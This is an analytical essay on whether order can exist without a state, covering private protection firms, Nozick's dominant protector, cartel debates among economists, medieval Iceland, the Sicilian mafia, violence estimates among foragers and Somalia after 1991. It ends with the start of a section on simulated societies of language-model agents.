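The economist Murray Rothbard proposed that competing private firms take over the work of police and courts. In a note to his book, Gambetta remarks that such a society already exists in Sicily and "can hardly be described as a success". The libertarian reviewer in Mises Daily finds this absurd because Italy has a government, so Sicily can't show what private protection would be like without one. Selling such protection is also illegal, so the trade attracts people willing to break the law. Gangsters likewise sold alcohol during Prohibition and left the business when it became legal.

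The reviewer is right that Sicily is not a fair test of legal protection firms. A mafioso has to work in secret to avoid jail, so his clients can't easily compare prices, complain in public or check his record. Legal firms could operate openly, and clients might leave one that tolerated theft.

The comparison with alcohol is less persuasive. Legal brewers don't shoot each other partly because they can sue a supplier who cheats them and call the police if someone burns down a warehouse. Rothbard's protection firms would have no police or court above them. Legalization would also leave two of the mafia's incentives in place. A lawful guard who sends burglars next door would still give the neighbor a reason to hire him, and a lawful guarantor would still lose business when people learn to trust one another.

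Competition might restrain such firms if clients could change protector without moving house. Mafias prevent this by dividing up territory, which they do to raise their income and avoid fighting over each other's clients. These motives have little to do with being illegal, so legal protectors would have them too.

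## How order without a sovereign breaks down

Protectors who divide up territory can avoid fighting over clients until one of them grows strong enough to ignore the boundaries. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that competition would produce a *dominant protector*, one able to overrule its rivals, even if nobody set out to rule. If he was right, private protection would eventually produce a sovereign.

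### Nozick's path to a single protector

Nozick imagines people who have no government and mostly respect one another's rights. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, summarize his reasoning before testing it in a laboratory. It has four steps:

1. People form associations whose members all come when one of them calls for help.
2. This soon becomes a nuisance. A paranoid member can keep calling everyone out, and two members who quarrel can each summon the rest against the other. The associations therefore hire specialists and adopt a procedure for judging complaints.
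3. Clients of different associations quarrel, and the associations take opposite sides. If one association usually wins the fights, the loser's clients move to it. If each wins close to home, people near the border move or switch, and each association ends up with an area to itself. If neither can win, they tire of fighting and accept a common way of settling disputes.
4. In every case, nearly everyone in an area comes under a single system. Its enforcers then stop the remaining outsiders from taking the law into their own hands, and protect them in return.

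The argument depends on protection being a relative good. Unlike the second-best baker in town, who still sells edible bread, the second-best protector may lose every fight with the best one. Nozick describes the weaker firms as "caught in a declining spiral", in which clients leave, the firm weakens further, and more clients leave.

His case of evenly matched rivals is less convincing. Two firms that share a judge still have their own armed men. They amount to a sovereign only if they can overrule everyone else and will act together to do it. Economists have argued for decades about whether such firms would act together.

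### Can protectors cooperate without colluding?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks they would. He set out his argument in Cowen (1992), *Law as a Public Good*, and restated it in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* as four premises about firms that sell protection:

1. A firm on bad terms with the other firms can't attract clients. A shopper doesn't mind if her supermarket is in a price war, but she does mind if other protectors ignore her protector's decisions.
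2. Firms with different legal codes need a way to reach one final decision when their clients clash, so they must have contracts with one another.
3. Firms that cooperate in this way could also use force together to dominate the market.
4. Their network is stable only if it can put down a firm that rejects the arbitrators' decisions. It could use the same force against a firm that breaks a price agreement.

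New competitors and cheating members normally break up a cartel. But a network of protection agencies that acts as a cartel can refuse to deal with them, which leaves them unable to find clients. Cowen concludes that the network could divide the market into exclusive territories and start collecting taxes.

David Friedman accepts that the network could use force this way but doubts that it would. He expects an outlaw firm, which settles every dispute by fighting, to lose clients because fighting is expensive, so nobody needs to organize against it. Cowen answers that such a firm might do well by promising never to hand over a guilty client. Friedman also expects there to be too many protectors for them to collude. Cowen replies that the many police forces in the United States cooperate, and that what matters is how many bodies can make a final decision. He adds that if there are too many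 firms to organize a cartel, there are also too many to organize the punishment of outlaws.

The economist Bryan Caplan disputes this last step in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). He argues that boycotting a violent firm is in each firm's own interest, because dealing with it may get employees killed, whereas boycotting a firm that merely charges less means giving up a profitable deal for the benefit of the whole industry. Firms could therefore shun outlaws without being able to shun price-cutters. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) develops this into a distinction between self-enforcing and non-self-enforcing cooperation.

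Caplan also doubts that protection firms would need a strong network. A bank can't issue a widely accepted credit card alone, so expulsion from Visa would end its credit card business. But most crime is local, and a protection firm in Los Angeles would seldom have a dispute with one in Boston. Perhaps twenty local firms could make agreements in pairs. An expelled firm could also still earn money from patrols and guard work. Caplan presents all this as somewhat speculative.

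Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, concede that fixing prices takes more organization than arbitrating disputes, but they deny that arbitration is as simple as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Two firms that back opposite sides of a dispute are in the same position as two mafiosi whose clients quarrel. Each wants the other to give way, but would rather give way than fight. Since their clients will quarrel again, each has a reason to fight early to show that it won't back down.

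An arbitrator can settle a dispute between protection firms by telling them whose turn it is to back down or, better, who is in the right. But someone then has to choose arbitrators, admit members and expel those who defy a ruling. A network that can do this can also vote not to arbitrate with a new firm, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. Its members then stand firm in every dispute with Young Guns, so the new firm must either fight constantly or keep letting its clients down. Members have little reason to give in, since they would lose clients by backing down to a newcomer. The network can also stop hiring any arbitrator who works for Young Guns, and such work is easier to detect than a secret price cut.

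How well this works depends on where an expelled firm can go. Suppose arbitrating with Young Guns would save a member 5 a year, and membership is worth 20 a year. The member will refuse to arbitrate if it thinks the chance of expulsion is above one in four. If a rival network would take it in on terms worth 17, expulsion costs it only 3, and even certain expulsion won't deter it. Caplan expects rival networks to exist, as Visa and Mastercard do. Cowen and Sutter point to American college sports, where universities created an association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. By 1952 it was punishing members who paid their players, and the existence of a rival association did not prevent this.

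Cowen and Sutter seem to be right that protectors could keep newcomers out. Skaperdas reports that the American Mafia enforced cartels in several industries, which shows that people who sell force will use it against competition if someone pays them. Cowen and Sutter's argument that protectors would go from blocking newcomers to collecting taxes is weaker, and they call it speculative themselves. They also point out that governments exist everywhere. This is good evidence that sovereigns tend to win, but not that they grew out of arbitration networks, since many governments arrived by conquest.

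In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a compromise in which private firms would supply law but be subject to antitrust rules. This would answer Cowen's objection if somebody could enforce the rules against all the protectors at once, but anybody who could do that would be a sovereign.

### Six people and forty minutes

Smith and colleagues ran an experiment in which Nozick's process could happen. They put 72 students in groups of six for forty minutes, without telling them how long the session would last. Each student started with between 19 and 29 units, depending on a quiz score. A unit earned money every second unless its owner turned it into a weapon or a defense. An attack's probability of success was the attacker's offensive units divided by the sum of those units and the target's defensive units. A successful attack normally took one earning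 unit. Someone who kept 24 units earning throughout would have made $44.35, but the students made $14.50 on average.

In half of the twelve sessions, players could also form associations. Members automatically shared their defenses, could lend one another their weapons and had a private chat room. The results varied widely:

| Session | What happened to the associations | Average share of units earning money |
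|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few formed, late and briefly | 22.7% |
| 2 | Two of three members each, then a truce | 34.4% |
| 3 | All six joined one, kept robbing one another, and split up | 17.6% |
| 4 | Two for much of the session, then one with four of the five active players | 26.7% |
| 5 | Two pairs, one of which grew to five members | 13.3% |
| 6 | Two, then one that took in everybody | 51.4% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that players had no inevitable tendency to form a single group. This is fair, but the results support Nozick's prediction more than that conclusion suggests. Sessions 5 and 6 ended with at least five of the six players in one association, and session 4 was heading that way. In session 3, though, the single association existed in name only.

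Associations did not make the players better off. On average, 27.7 percent of units were earning money when players could form associations and 35.1 percent when they could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every session without associations, somebody suggested that they all stop fighting, but this happened in only half of the sessions with associations. Players also wrote "they" or "them" more than five times as often when they could form associations. Smith and colleagues suspect that belonging to a group distracted people from the problem they all shared.

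The design also made it hard for anyone to take over. Winners could not capture weapons or defenses, and most victories gained them only one unit. Nobody could expel a troublesome member. A victorious warlord can usually capture weapons and defenses and expel troublesome members, and he also takes land and men.

### When strength feeds on itself

How much a victory brings in is central to Hirshleifer (1995), *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. The economist Jack Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources with nobody regulating them from above. He treats it as a kind of order, though a fragile one. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. If two sides put efforts *A* and *B* into fighting, the first side's share of the resources is

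*A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive fighting is. When *m* is low, a side that fights twice as hard gains only a little more, but when *m* is high, a side with a small advantage wins nearly everything.

Suppose two clans share a valley of 100 fields, and each always spends the same fraction of its harvest on fighting. One clan starts with 60 fields, so its effort is one and a half times its rival's. After each round of fighting, it holds this many fields:

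| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 53 | 51 |
| *m* = 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| *m* = 2 | 60 | 69 | 84 | 96 |

If the decisiveness of fighting is below 1, the clans drift back toward equality. If it is above 1, each victory helps the bigger clan win the next, and that clan soon becomes the valley's sovereign. Nozick's declining spiral therefore depends on his unstated assumption that fighting is this decisive.

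Anarchy can also fail when *m* is below 1, because people have to eat. In the simplest version of the model, the clans choose how much to fight, and their land eventually settles in the ratio of their fighting fractions raised to the power *m*/(1 − *m*). For two equal clans, spending 1 percent more on fighting brings *m*/(2(1 − *m*)) percent more land. If a clan already spends a fraction *f*, it also cuts what each field contributes to the food supply by *f*/(1 − *f*) percent. The clan stops adding fighters when these are equal, which gives

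*f* = *m*/(2 − *m*).

When *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, is 0.5, each clan uses a third of its resources on fighting and has about 33 left to live on. When *m* is 0.8, it uses two thirds and has about 17 left. If a clan needs 25 to survive, anarchy breaks down in the second case even though neither clan could have conquered the other. Hirshleifer therefore argues that anarchy lasts only if fighting is indecisive enough and incomes stay above the minimum people need. When it fails, he expects either a hierarchy or a formless condition he calls "amorphy".

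The model explains why walls and distance help independent groups survive, since both make it harder to turn an advantage into a conquest. It is less useful for prediction, because nobody can determine *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, from a map, and after somebody has won it is easy to conclude that fighting must have been decisive.

### Rivals and settled bandits

Competition between armed protectors may mostly produce more fighting, rather than lower prices as it does among bakers. Suppose the protection payments from a valley are worth 60, and equally strong rivals contest them with *m* at 1. If each spends whatever maximizes its own expected profit, total spending on fighting is 30 with two rivals, 40 with three and 50 with six, compared with zero for a single protector.

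In 2012, Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas modeled a market of this kind, in which peasants pay warriors to protect them from bandits. According to Pavlov and Sardell's summary, competing protectors leave peasants worse off than they would be with a monopolist or with no paid protection. Organizing their own defense does not solve the peasants' problem, because that arrangement is unstable. These results apply to a model in which protectors compete by force. If clients could leave freely and firms could gain nothing by attacking one another, competition might benefit clients as it does in ordinary markets such as baking.

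Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why a monopolist might treat people better than roving bandits do. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A "stationary" bandit, who settles down and expects to collect every year, has a reason to leave people enough to go on producing and to keep other bandits out. If people would produce 100 untaxed, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax, he does best with a rate of 50 percent. People then produce 50, of which he takes 25 and they keep 25. Under a bandit who takes everything, they would produce nothing.

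Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested the idea in *On the Origins of the State* (2020), using surveys in eastern Congo, where armed groups controlled many mines. When the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, where they collected taxes and provided protection. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so it is easy to tax at the mine. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, they settled in and taxed the villages where miners spent their earnings. Households were better off under a settled group from a militia or the army.

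The contrast between the minerals strongly supports Olson, because a general increase in greed or disorder would not explain why the groups settled in different places. Much of the history comes from what villagers remembered years later, so the measure of welfare is less certain. The finding also does not show that order can exist without a sovereign, because an armed group that nobody in the village can overrule is a sovereign there. The villagers may have been better off with one such group than with several.

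### Iceland, from 39 chieftaincies to one king

Because Icelandic chieftaincies were private property, capable men could take over from incompetent ones. But a rich family could also collect several, and by the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families controlled nearly all of the original 39.

Church taxes probably helped Iceland's chieftains gain power over farmers. Iceland introduced a tithe in 1097, and about half of it went to whoever owned the local church, often a chieftain. A farmer who changed chieftains still owed the tithe. Once one family held every chieftaincy in a district, changing became difficult, because a chieftain several days' ride away couldn't offer much protection. Farmers in those districts lost the power that competition between chieftains had given them.

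The leading families then fought one another for about forty years, a period known as the Age of the Sturlungs after one of them. The best-known Sturlung, the historian and poet Snorri Sturluson, visited Norway in 1218–20, became a retainer of King Hákon and promised to bring Iceland under the king's rule, but did little about it. In the 1230s his nephew Sturla Sighvatsson pursued the same task with more energy, attacked his rivals and drove Snorri off his own estate. Two other chieftains, Gissur Thorvaldsson and Kolbein the Young, joined forces against Sturla and killed him in 1238 at Örlygsstaðir, in the largest battle ever fought in Iceland. Three years later, Gissur's men killed Snorri in his cellar. Gissur had a letter from the king, who regarded Snorri as a traitor.

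Sturla's brother, Thórd Kakali, came home from Norway to take revenge and defeated Kolbein's successor in 1246. He and Gissur then took their dispute to the king instead of fighting for the whole country, and the king sent Thórd back in 1247 to govern on his behalf. Thórd soon controlled most of Iceland. In 1250 the king recalled him and never let him return.

By then Hákon had a legal claim to much of the country as well. He had confiscated Snorri's chieftaincies, and other chieftains had transferred theirs to him in exchange for his support. In 1258 he made Gissur an earl. The farmers and chieftains of the north and much of the south swore to pay him tax in 1262, and the rest of the country followed by 1264, without a Norwegian army having landed. In return, the king promised peace, Icelandic law and a regular supply of ships.

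Most of this comes from sagas by Sturla Thórdarson, another of Snorri's nephews, who fought in the wars and later served the Norwegian crown. He knew the people involved, but he had reasons to make royal rule look like the natural outcome. The outline of events is secure, but it is harder to say whether the Commonwealth would have fallen without Norway. An Icelandic family might eventually have conquered the island, but the king's support for one chieftain after another stopped any of them from doing so for himself.

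### The Corleonesi and the Commission

The Sicilian mafia had a council, the Commission, to prevent a takeover of this kind. It represented the families of Palermo province, which were supposed to get its consent before killing anyone important. The Commission collapsed during a mafia war in the early 1960s, and the bosses revived it in the 1970s. The richest bosses, Stefano Bontade and Salvatore Inzerillo, ran families in Palermo and made fortunes from heroin.

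The family from Corleone, a town in the hills to the south, had less money and fewer contacts. Its leaders, Luciano Leggio and later Salvatore Riina, made up for this with secrecy. They hid their members' names from the other families and recruited allies inside those families, so a boss could not tell how many of his own men he could rely on.

The Corleone faction also used the Commission's rules. In 1978 the Commission expelled its head, Gaetano Badalamenti, an ally of Bontade. His replacement, Michele Greco, appeared neutral but sided with Corleone. That year, gunmen also killed two of Bontade's allies elsewhere in Sicily. Bontade still had his own family and territory, but he had lost friends who might have fought for him, and his enemies now had a majority on the Commission, which was supposed to protect him.

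Gunmen shot Bontade dead in Palermo on April 23, 1981, and Inzerillo less than three weeks later. Men from their own circles had helped set them up. Over the next two years the Corleonesi and their allies killed several hundred people, including relatives of men who had fled. Riina replaced the bosses of the defeated families with men loyal to him and redrew the territories. He then turned on some of his allies. Rosario Riccobono, a Palermo boss who had betrayed old friends to join the winning side, disappeared with several of his men in late 1982.

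The episode closely fits Cowen's dilemma, because a network had the authority to expel members for breaking the rules and one faction used it to remove a rival. But the faction gained control in a different way than Cowen describes. He expects members to collude because they all profit, whereas most of the Commission's members lost their independence and many lost their lives. Each killing seemed to the other members to be somebody else's concern, until too few opponents remained to resist together.

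Much of the inside story comes from mafiosi on the losing side, above all Tommaso Buscetta, who had strong reason to describe the old leaders as men of honor and Riina as a traitor. The list of victims supports their account of who won, but not their claim that the old leaders had behaved better. Riina's victory exposed him to the state, because defeated men with nobody left to protect them began to talk to judges. Police arrested him in January 1993, after his men murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino.

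### Early signs and what resisted them

These arrangements can fail in four ways, and each gives some warning:

| Failure | What happens | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | One protector becomes able to overrule the others | The number of independent protectors falls, and the losers' clients have nowhere else to go |
| Collusion | Several protectors act as one toward their clients | Protectors refuse to arbitrate with newcomers or accept one another's clients |
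| Exhaustion | Fighting uses up what people need to live on | Both sides keep adding weapons and neither gains ground |
| Outside conquest | A foreign power becomes the sovereign | People inside take their quarrels, or owe their positions, to the foreign power |

Real collapses combine these causes. Iceland was already close to a takeover when the king intervened, and a feud that spreads by mistake can exhaust both sides. Some arrangements decay without any of the four, as when a community grows too large for news of cheating to reach everyone.

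Neutral parties can stop a takeover if they join the weaker side early, as Nuer sections often did when a fight was uneven. Gissur and Kolbein did the same against Sturla and succeeded, but Gissur then became the threat. In Palermo, secrecy made it hard even to tell which side was weaker.

Clients resist collusion best when they can leave, as foreign merchants in Iceland could and a chieftain's tenants could not.

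Two equally matched sides can agree to stop before they are exhausted, but neither wants to disarm first. In the second of Smith and colleagues' sessions with associations, a player asked the other side to "take your units out of offense so i can trust you". Both sides did so a few units at a time, and one discussed how it would retaliate if the other cheated. All the players could see each other's weapons on the screen, so neither side had to rely on promises.

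People without a sovereign have sometimes refused to make even a small first concession to an outside power. According to Snorri's history of the Norwegian kings, King Olaf asked the Icelanders in the 1020s for Grímsey, an island off the north coast. A farmer named Einar argued at the Althing that Olaf might be a good king but his successors might not be, and that an army based on Grímsey could threaten every farm on the coast. The Icelanders refused Olaf's request. Snorri wrote this account two centuries later, after he had promised Iceland to King Hákon.

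## How violent societies without a state have been

The most direct test of how well people contained violence without a sovereign is how many of them died from it. The Icelandic Commonwealth lasted for more than three centuries, but many people can die violently even under a long-lasting arrangement.

### How researchers count violent deaths

Researchers report either violent deaths per 100,000 people a year or the share of all deaths caused by violence. In a small population, a few killings make both figures high.

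Suppose one adult is killed every ten years in a valley of 200 adults. That is one death per 2,000 adult years of life, or 50 per 100,000 adults a year, roughly fifty times the homicide rate in much of Western Europe today. If 2.5 percent of the adults die each year from all causes, 50 die in a decade, and violence accounts for 2 percent of adult deaths. A second killing in the same decade would double both the homicide rate and the share of deaths due to violence.

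It is also hard to tell whether a valley is peaceful or just had no killings while an anthropologist was there. If killings happen at random, on average once every ten years, an anthropologist who stays for two years has an 82 percent chance of seeing none.

The share of deaths caused by violence depends on what else people die of. If disease and accidents killed half as many people in the valley, violence's share would almost double, even though nobody had become more violent.

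### The high estimates

In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley estimated that a typical tribal society lost about half a percent of its population to war each year, or 500 per 100,000. Many of his cases were village farmers rather than foragers.

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, the economist Bowles (2009) asked whether fighting between groups had killed enough people to favor the evolution of altruism, since groups with self-sacrificing members would be more likely to win. He looked only at people who lived mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. He examined 34 sources, found problems in 14 and could correct three of those. This left 23 estimates, 15 from archaeology and 8 from anthropologists' and historians' accounts.

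On average, war caused 14 percent of adult deaths. At the valley's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, that would be 350 deaths per 100,000 adults a year, not far from Keeley's figure. But the estimates ranged from zero at a site in Niger to 46 percent at a cemetery in Nubia. Another Nubian site nearby, of about the same age, had an estimate of 3 percent. With so much variation, the average is a poor guide to any particular society.

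### The challenge from mobile foragers

The anthropologist Douglas Fry and his colleague Patrik Söderberg doubted that war was common among foragers who regularly moved camp. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), they examined the earliest high-quality descriptions of 21 such societies, taken from a standard sample that anthropologists use for comparisons, and found 148 lethal events. Nearly half occurred in one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

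| Reason for the killing | Tiwi | Other 20 societies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal disputes, including revenge on a particular killer | 24 | 50 |
| Disputes between groups | 38 | 12 |
| Feuds between families | 0 | 6 |
| Executions, including of outsiders | 4 | 6 |
| Accidents and starvation cannibalism | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **69** | **79** |

In 55 percent of the lethal events with clear information, one person killed one other person. Ten of the 21 societies had no killing by two or more people acting together. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of the killings were homicides, a few were feuds and a minority were war.

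This is good evidence about why mobile foragers killed each other, but it can't establish how often they did. Fry and Söderberg counted events without dividing them by the number of people or years each description covered. They found four events for the !Kung of the Kalahari in their sources, whereas the anthropologist Richard Lee had learned of 22 by systematically asking !Kung about past killings.

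The distinction between homicide and war also matters less for questions about order than for questions about evolution. People who might be killed in a quarrel over a lover or stolen honey can't count on being safe, even if no other band ever attacks them.

### Why the estimates differ

In his reply, *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) points out that he and his critics had measured different things. If violence causes a fifth of all deaths, and 40 percent of those deaths come from fighting between groups, war causes 8 percent of all deaths even though most killings are homicides. The Tiwi are the only society in both samples. They were by far the most violent in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but Bowles's estimate for them, 10 percent of deaths, is below the average in his.

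Bowles also defines war differently from Fry and Söderberg. If three brothers ambushed a man from another band because he had killed their father, Bowles would count this as war, because members of one group joined in attacking a member of another. Fry and Söderberg would probably count it as personal revenge.

**Choice of societies.** Bowles included settled foragers, such as the fishing peoples of British Columbia, among whom he estimated that war caused 23 percent of deaths. Fry and Söderberg excluded settled foragers. In earlier work, Fry had found that 62 percent of mobile forager societies did not make war, while all the foragers with horses or a complex social hierarchy did. Bowles argues that settled foragers were common before farming and that excluding them biases the estimate downward.

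His own sample may have the opposite bias. He could use only groups with estimates of war deaths, and researchers are more likely to make such estimates where there has been a lot of war. In *Pinker's List* (2013), the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson similarly criticizes the prehistoric cases that the psychologist Steven Pinker used to argue that violence has declined. Our World in Data's *Data review* checked Pinker's figures against the original sources and corrected some of them after criticism from Fry.

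**Contact with states.** Bowles notes that all 21 of Fry and Söderberg's societies were under at least the formal authority of a state when anthropologists described them. He thinks this reduced fighting, and cites research on the Inupiaq of Alaska, whose groups fought one another very often before the state arrived. But contact could also increase fighting when settlers brought guns and drove groups onto each other's land. Fry and Söderberg's follow-up, *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux*, disputes the idea that contact always makes foragers less violent.

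Fry and Söderberg object that Bowles counted indigenous people who were killed by ranchers and settlers. Bowles replies that this affects only two of his 23 estimates, and that dropping both lowers the average from 14 to 13 percent.

In *Proving Communal Warfare Among Hunter-Gatherers*, Gat (2015) tries to avoid the problem by relying heavily on Aboriginal Australia, where most foragers had neither states nor farmers as neighbors before the British arrived in 1788. He concludes that hunter-gatherers did fight communal wars. But the evidence doesn't show one typical level of violence, since Bowles's three Australian estimates range from 4 to 21 percent.

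Skeletons can show violence from long before any state existed. But a spear through the stomach may leave no mark on bone, and an arrowhead in a spine doesn't show who shot it. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* suggests that most lethal injuries came from fights between groups, because killing its own members would have weakened a small community. That is plausible, but Fry and Söderberg's cases show that foragers often killed people they lived with.

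*Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* used strontium in human remains, which reflects where a person lived, to look for outsiders among the victims of violence. It found few, which suggests that the violence was mostly among people from the same coast, though they could still have belonged to rival groups.

The dispute has narrowed somewhat. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, which reviews the later literature, reports that mobile foragers do wage war, but that its scale, frequency and severity vary. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki attributes some of the dispute's intensity to the assumption that the answer will show whether modern people are peaceful or warlike by nature. The question of order doesn't depend on which is true, because people with the same nature can live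 under very different arrangements.

### Does organization reduce killing?

Few researchers have compared violence across stateless societies with different institutions. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar does so in *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*. He finds that among hunter-gatherers, violence accounts for a larger share of deaths in larger living groups. Among settled cultivators the share levels off, which he attributes to social institutions that helped villagers manage quarrels.

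This fits the idea that informal norms work best in small groups and that larger groups need more organization. But his main measure of homicide includes deaths in war, so it is an imperfect measure of how well neighbors got along. Villages that couldn't control violence may also have broken up before anyone could study them.

### Europe's long decline and Iceland's worst decades

The criminologist Manuel Eisner compiled estimates of homicide in Western Europe from the Middle Ages onward in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003). Rates were commonly between 20 and 50 per 100,000 a year in the late Middle Ages and fell to around 1 by the mid-twentieth century. States grew much stronger over the same period, which is a natural explanation for the decline.

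Killings among the elite and fights between men in public fell especially sharply, as one would expect if courts were replacing private revenge. But the series has no comparison group of similar Europeans who never acquired strong states. Literacy, religious discipline and ideas about honor also changed, and doctors learned to save people who would once have died of their wounds. A less violent population may also have been easier to govern.

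England already had royal courts and coroners in the thirteenth century, when its homicide rate was still above 20 per 100,000 people a year. Many of the medieval figures exist only because a ruler's officials investigated deaths. The series therefore compares weak states with stronger ones and provides little evidence about societies without one. It also leaves out war, which killed tens of millions of Europeans in the twentieth century.

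In his 1979 article on Iceland, David Friedman estimates that in the last violent decades of the Commonwealth, which had no executive, the annual rate of killings and executions was about the same as the American murder rate when he was writing. He bases this on about 350 deaths over 52 years in a population of about 70,000, or 9.6 per 100,000 a year. If the population was 60,000, the rate would be about 11.

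Either figure is very low for a civil war, and about half of England's homicide rate at the time. But Friedman's estimate relies on deaths recorded in sagas, which mostly left out ordinary people's quarrels, so it is best read as a minimum. It is still evidence against the idea that the Icelandic Commonwealth's final decades were a war of every man against every man.

### Somalia before and after 1991

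Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991, after 21 years under the dictator Siad Barre. In much of the country, people then relied on clan elders and customary law. In *Better off stateless*, Leeson (2007) compared 18 measures of development from 1985–1990 with the latest available figures, mostly from 2000–2005.

Fourteen of the indicators had improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to 48.5 years, infant mortality fell from 152 to 115 per 1,000 births, and the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 60 to 43 percent. Literacy and school enrollment fell, and access to clean water did not change. Recorded income per person also fell, but Leeson counts the change as unclear because he thinks the earlier figures were inflated.

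At least one of the improvements is almost certainly an error. The share of babies with a low birth weight supposedly fell from 16 percent to 0.3 percent, far below the level in any rich country. Benjamin Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh make a similar comparison in *Somalia after state collapse* and warn that all such data need extreme caution.

None of Leeson's 18 indicators for Somalia measures violence. He reports separately that war caused about 4 percent of deaths there, which he says is not far from homicide's 3.6 percent share in Mexico in 2001. But Somalis were dying at a much higher rate overall. If roughly 17 in every 1,000 Somalis and 5 in every 1,000 Mexicans died each year, war killed about 68 per 100,000 people in Somalia, not counting ordinary murders, and homicide killed about 18 per 100,000 in Mexico.

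Leeson also leaves out the first two years after the collapse, when civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people. He wants to compare life under a government with life without one, not with a war over who would form the next government. That is reasonable if the war was a passing stage, but people deciding whether to bring down a state can't leave it out. But the period he uses for life under a government includes the start of the civil war in 1988.

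Barre's government was easy to improve on. It tortured and killed opponents and seized land for his allies. By the end of the 1980s, the army and administration took 90 percent of the government's recurrent spending. Leeson argues that having no state can be better than having one this predatory, which is a much narrower claim than that people are better off without a state.

Comparing Somalia with its neighbors helps test whether its gains were part of a general improvement in the region. Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on several measures, but Ethiopia had larger percentage improvements in life expectancy, infant mortality and access to sanitation. Like Somalia, Ethiopia overthrew a brutal dictatorship in 1991, but it replaced the dictatorship with another government. Somalia's gains may therefore owe more to getting rid of a bad ruler than to having no government.

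Money from abroad is another possible explanation. Somalis overseas sent home large sums, and the United Nations brought in aid. Leeson replies that Barre had banned an earlier system for sending money, so the growth in remittances was partly a result of his fall. Kurtulus (2012), in *Exploring the Paradoxical Consequences of State Collapse*, finds that people in Lebanon also did relatively well after state authority broke down in 1975, although the Lebanese state had not been especially predatory. He attributes the outcomes in both countries mostly to outside money.

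National averages also hide large differences between regions. Somaliland and Puntland, in the north, built weak governments, and the United Nations reported that both were doing better than the south. In *War and famine, peace and light?*, Shortland, Christopoulou and Makatsoris (2013) used satellite images of night-time lights to track the economy from 1993 to 2009, and found that heavy fighting in the south led to a collapse in light. A summary from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes major cities disappearing from the images while refugee camps grew outside them.

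Trying to restore a state in Somalia did not bring a quick recovery. In 2004, Somali politicians formed a transitional government with foreign backing. In *Economic Activity, International Intervention, and Transitional Governance*, Bonneau and Hall (2020) compared Somalia's night-time lights, a proxy for economic activity, with a weighted average of other poor countries that had followed a similar path until then. Somalia's economy stagnated afterward, and they blame the new government for disrupting the informal institutions that had kept violence down. However, the government was set up in Kenya and did not control the capital until early 2007, so it is hard to see how it could have caused stagnation right away. The war that followed its attempt to take power is a more convincing cause of the later damage.

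### What the numbers allow one to say

The available rates cover different kinds of death, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide.

| Setting | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeley's typical tribal society | About 500 | Killings within the group |
| Somalia around 2000 | About 70, estimated from war's share of deaths | Ordinary murders |
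| Western Europe, late Middle Ages | About 20 to 50 | War |
| Iceland, 1208–1260 | About 10 | Killings that no saga mentions |
| Western Europe, mid-twentieth century | About 1 | War |

These figures aren't enough to rank feud, customary law and private protection. Most of the figures describe whole societies that used several arrangements at once, and nobody counted how many killings each one prevented.

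Societies without a state have varied widely in how violent they were. Some forager bands seem to have had few killings, while other stateless peoples lost a large share of their adults to war. Mobile foragers could walk away from a quarrel without leaving behind fields or stored food, an advantage most people lack.

Daily life in a well-run modern state is safer than in nearly all the stateless societies for which there are good figures. The gap is often more than tenfold, too large for counting errors to explain easily. But many people without a state have no prospect of getting a well-run one. For Somalis in 1990, their own government was one of the main threats to their lives and property.

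## Experiments with societies of AI agents

Researchers can put a group of AI agents in a simulated society, change one rule and run the simulation again. They can't do this with a historical society, for example by rerunning medieval Iceland without the king of Norway. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions. The agents in these experiments run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program describes the agent's situation to the model and lists the available actions. The model picks one, and the program computes the result.

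An agent can steal only if someone has written a command for stealing, and it can keep what it steals only if the program allows it. This makes the experiments easy to control, but it also means designers can build the result into the program in many ways, often without meaning to.

### From robbery to a single ruler

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, tested whether language models would follow Hobbes's path from war to a sovereign. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations out of date. Nine agents each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and each ate one unit of food a day. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents to look after themselves and gave each one scores for aggressiveness, greed and strength. Every day an agent could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away, though none ever gave anything away.

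The victim of a robbery could resist or submit. If it resisted, the program drew a winner at random, with better odds for the stronger side. If it submitted, the robber became its superior, who could take its food or land and was expected to protect it from everyone else.

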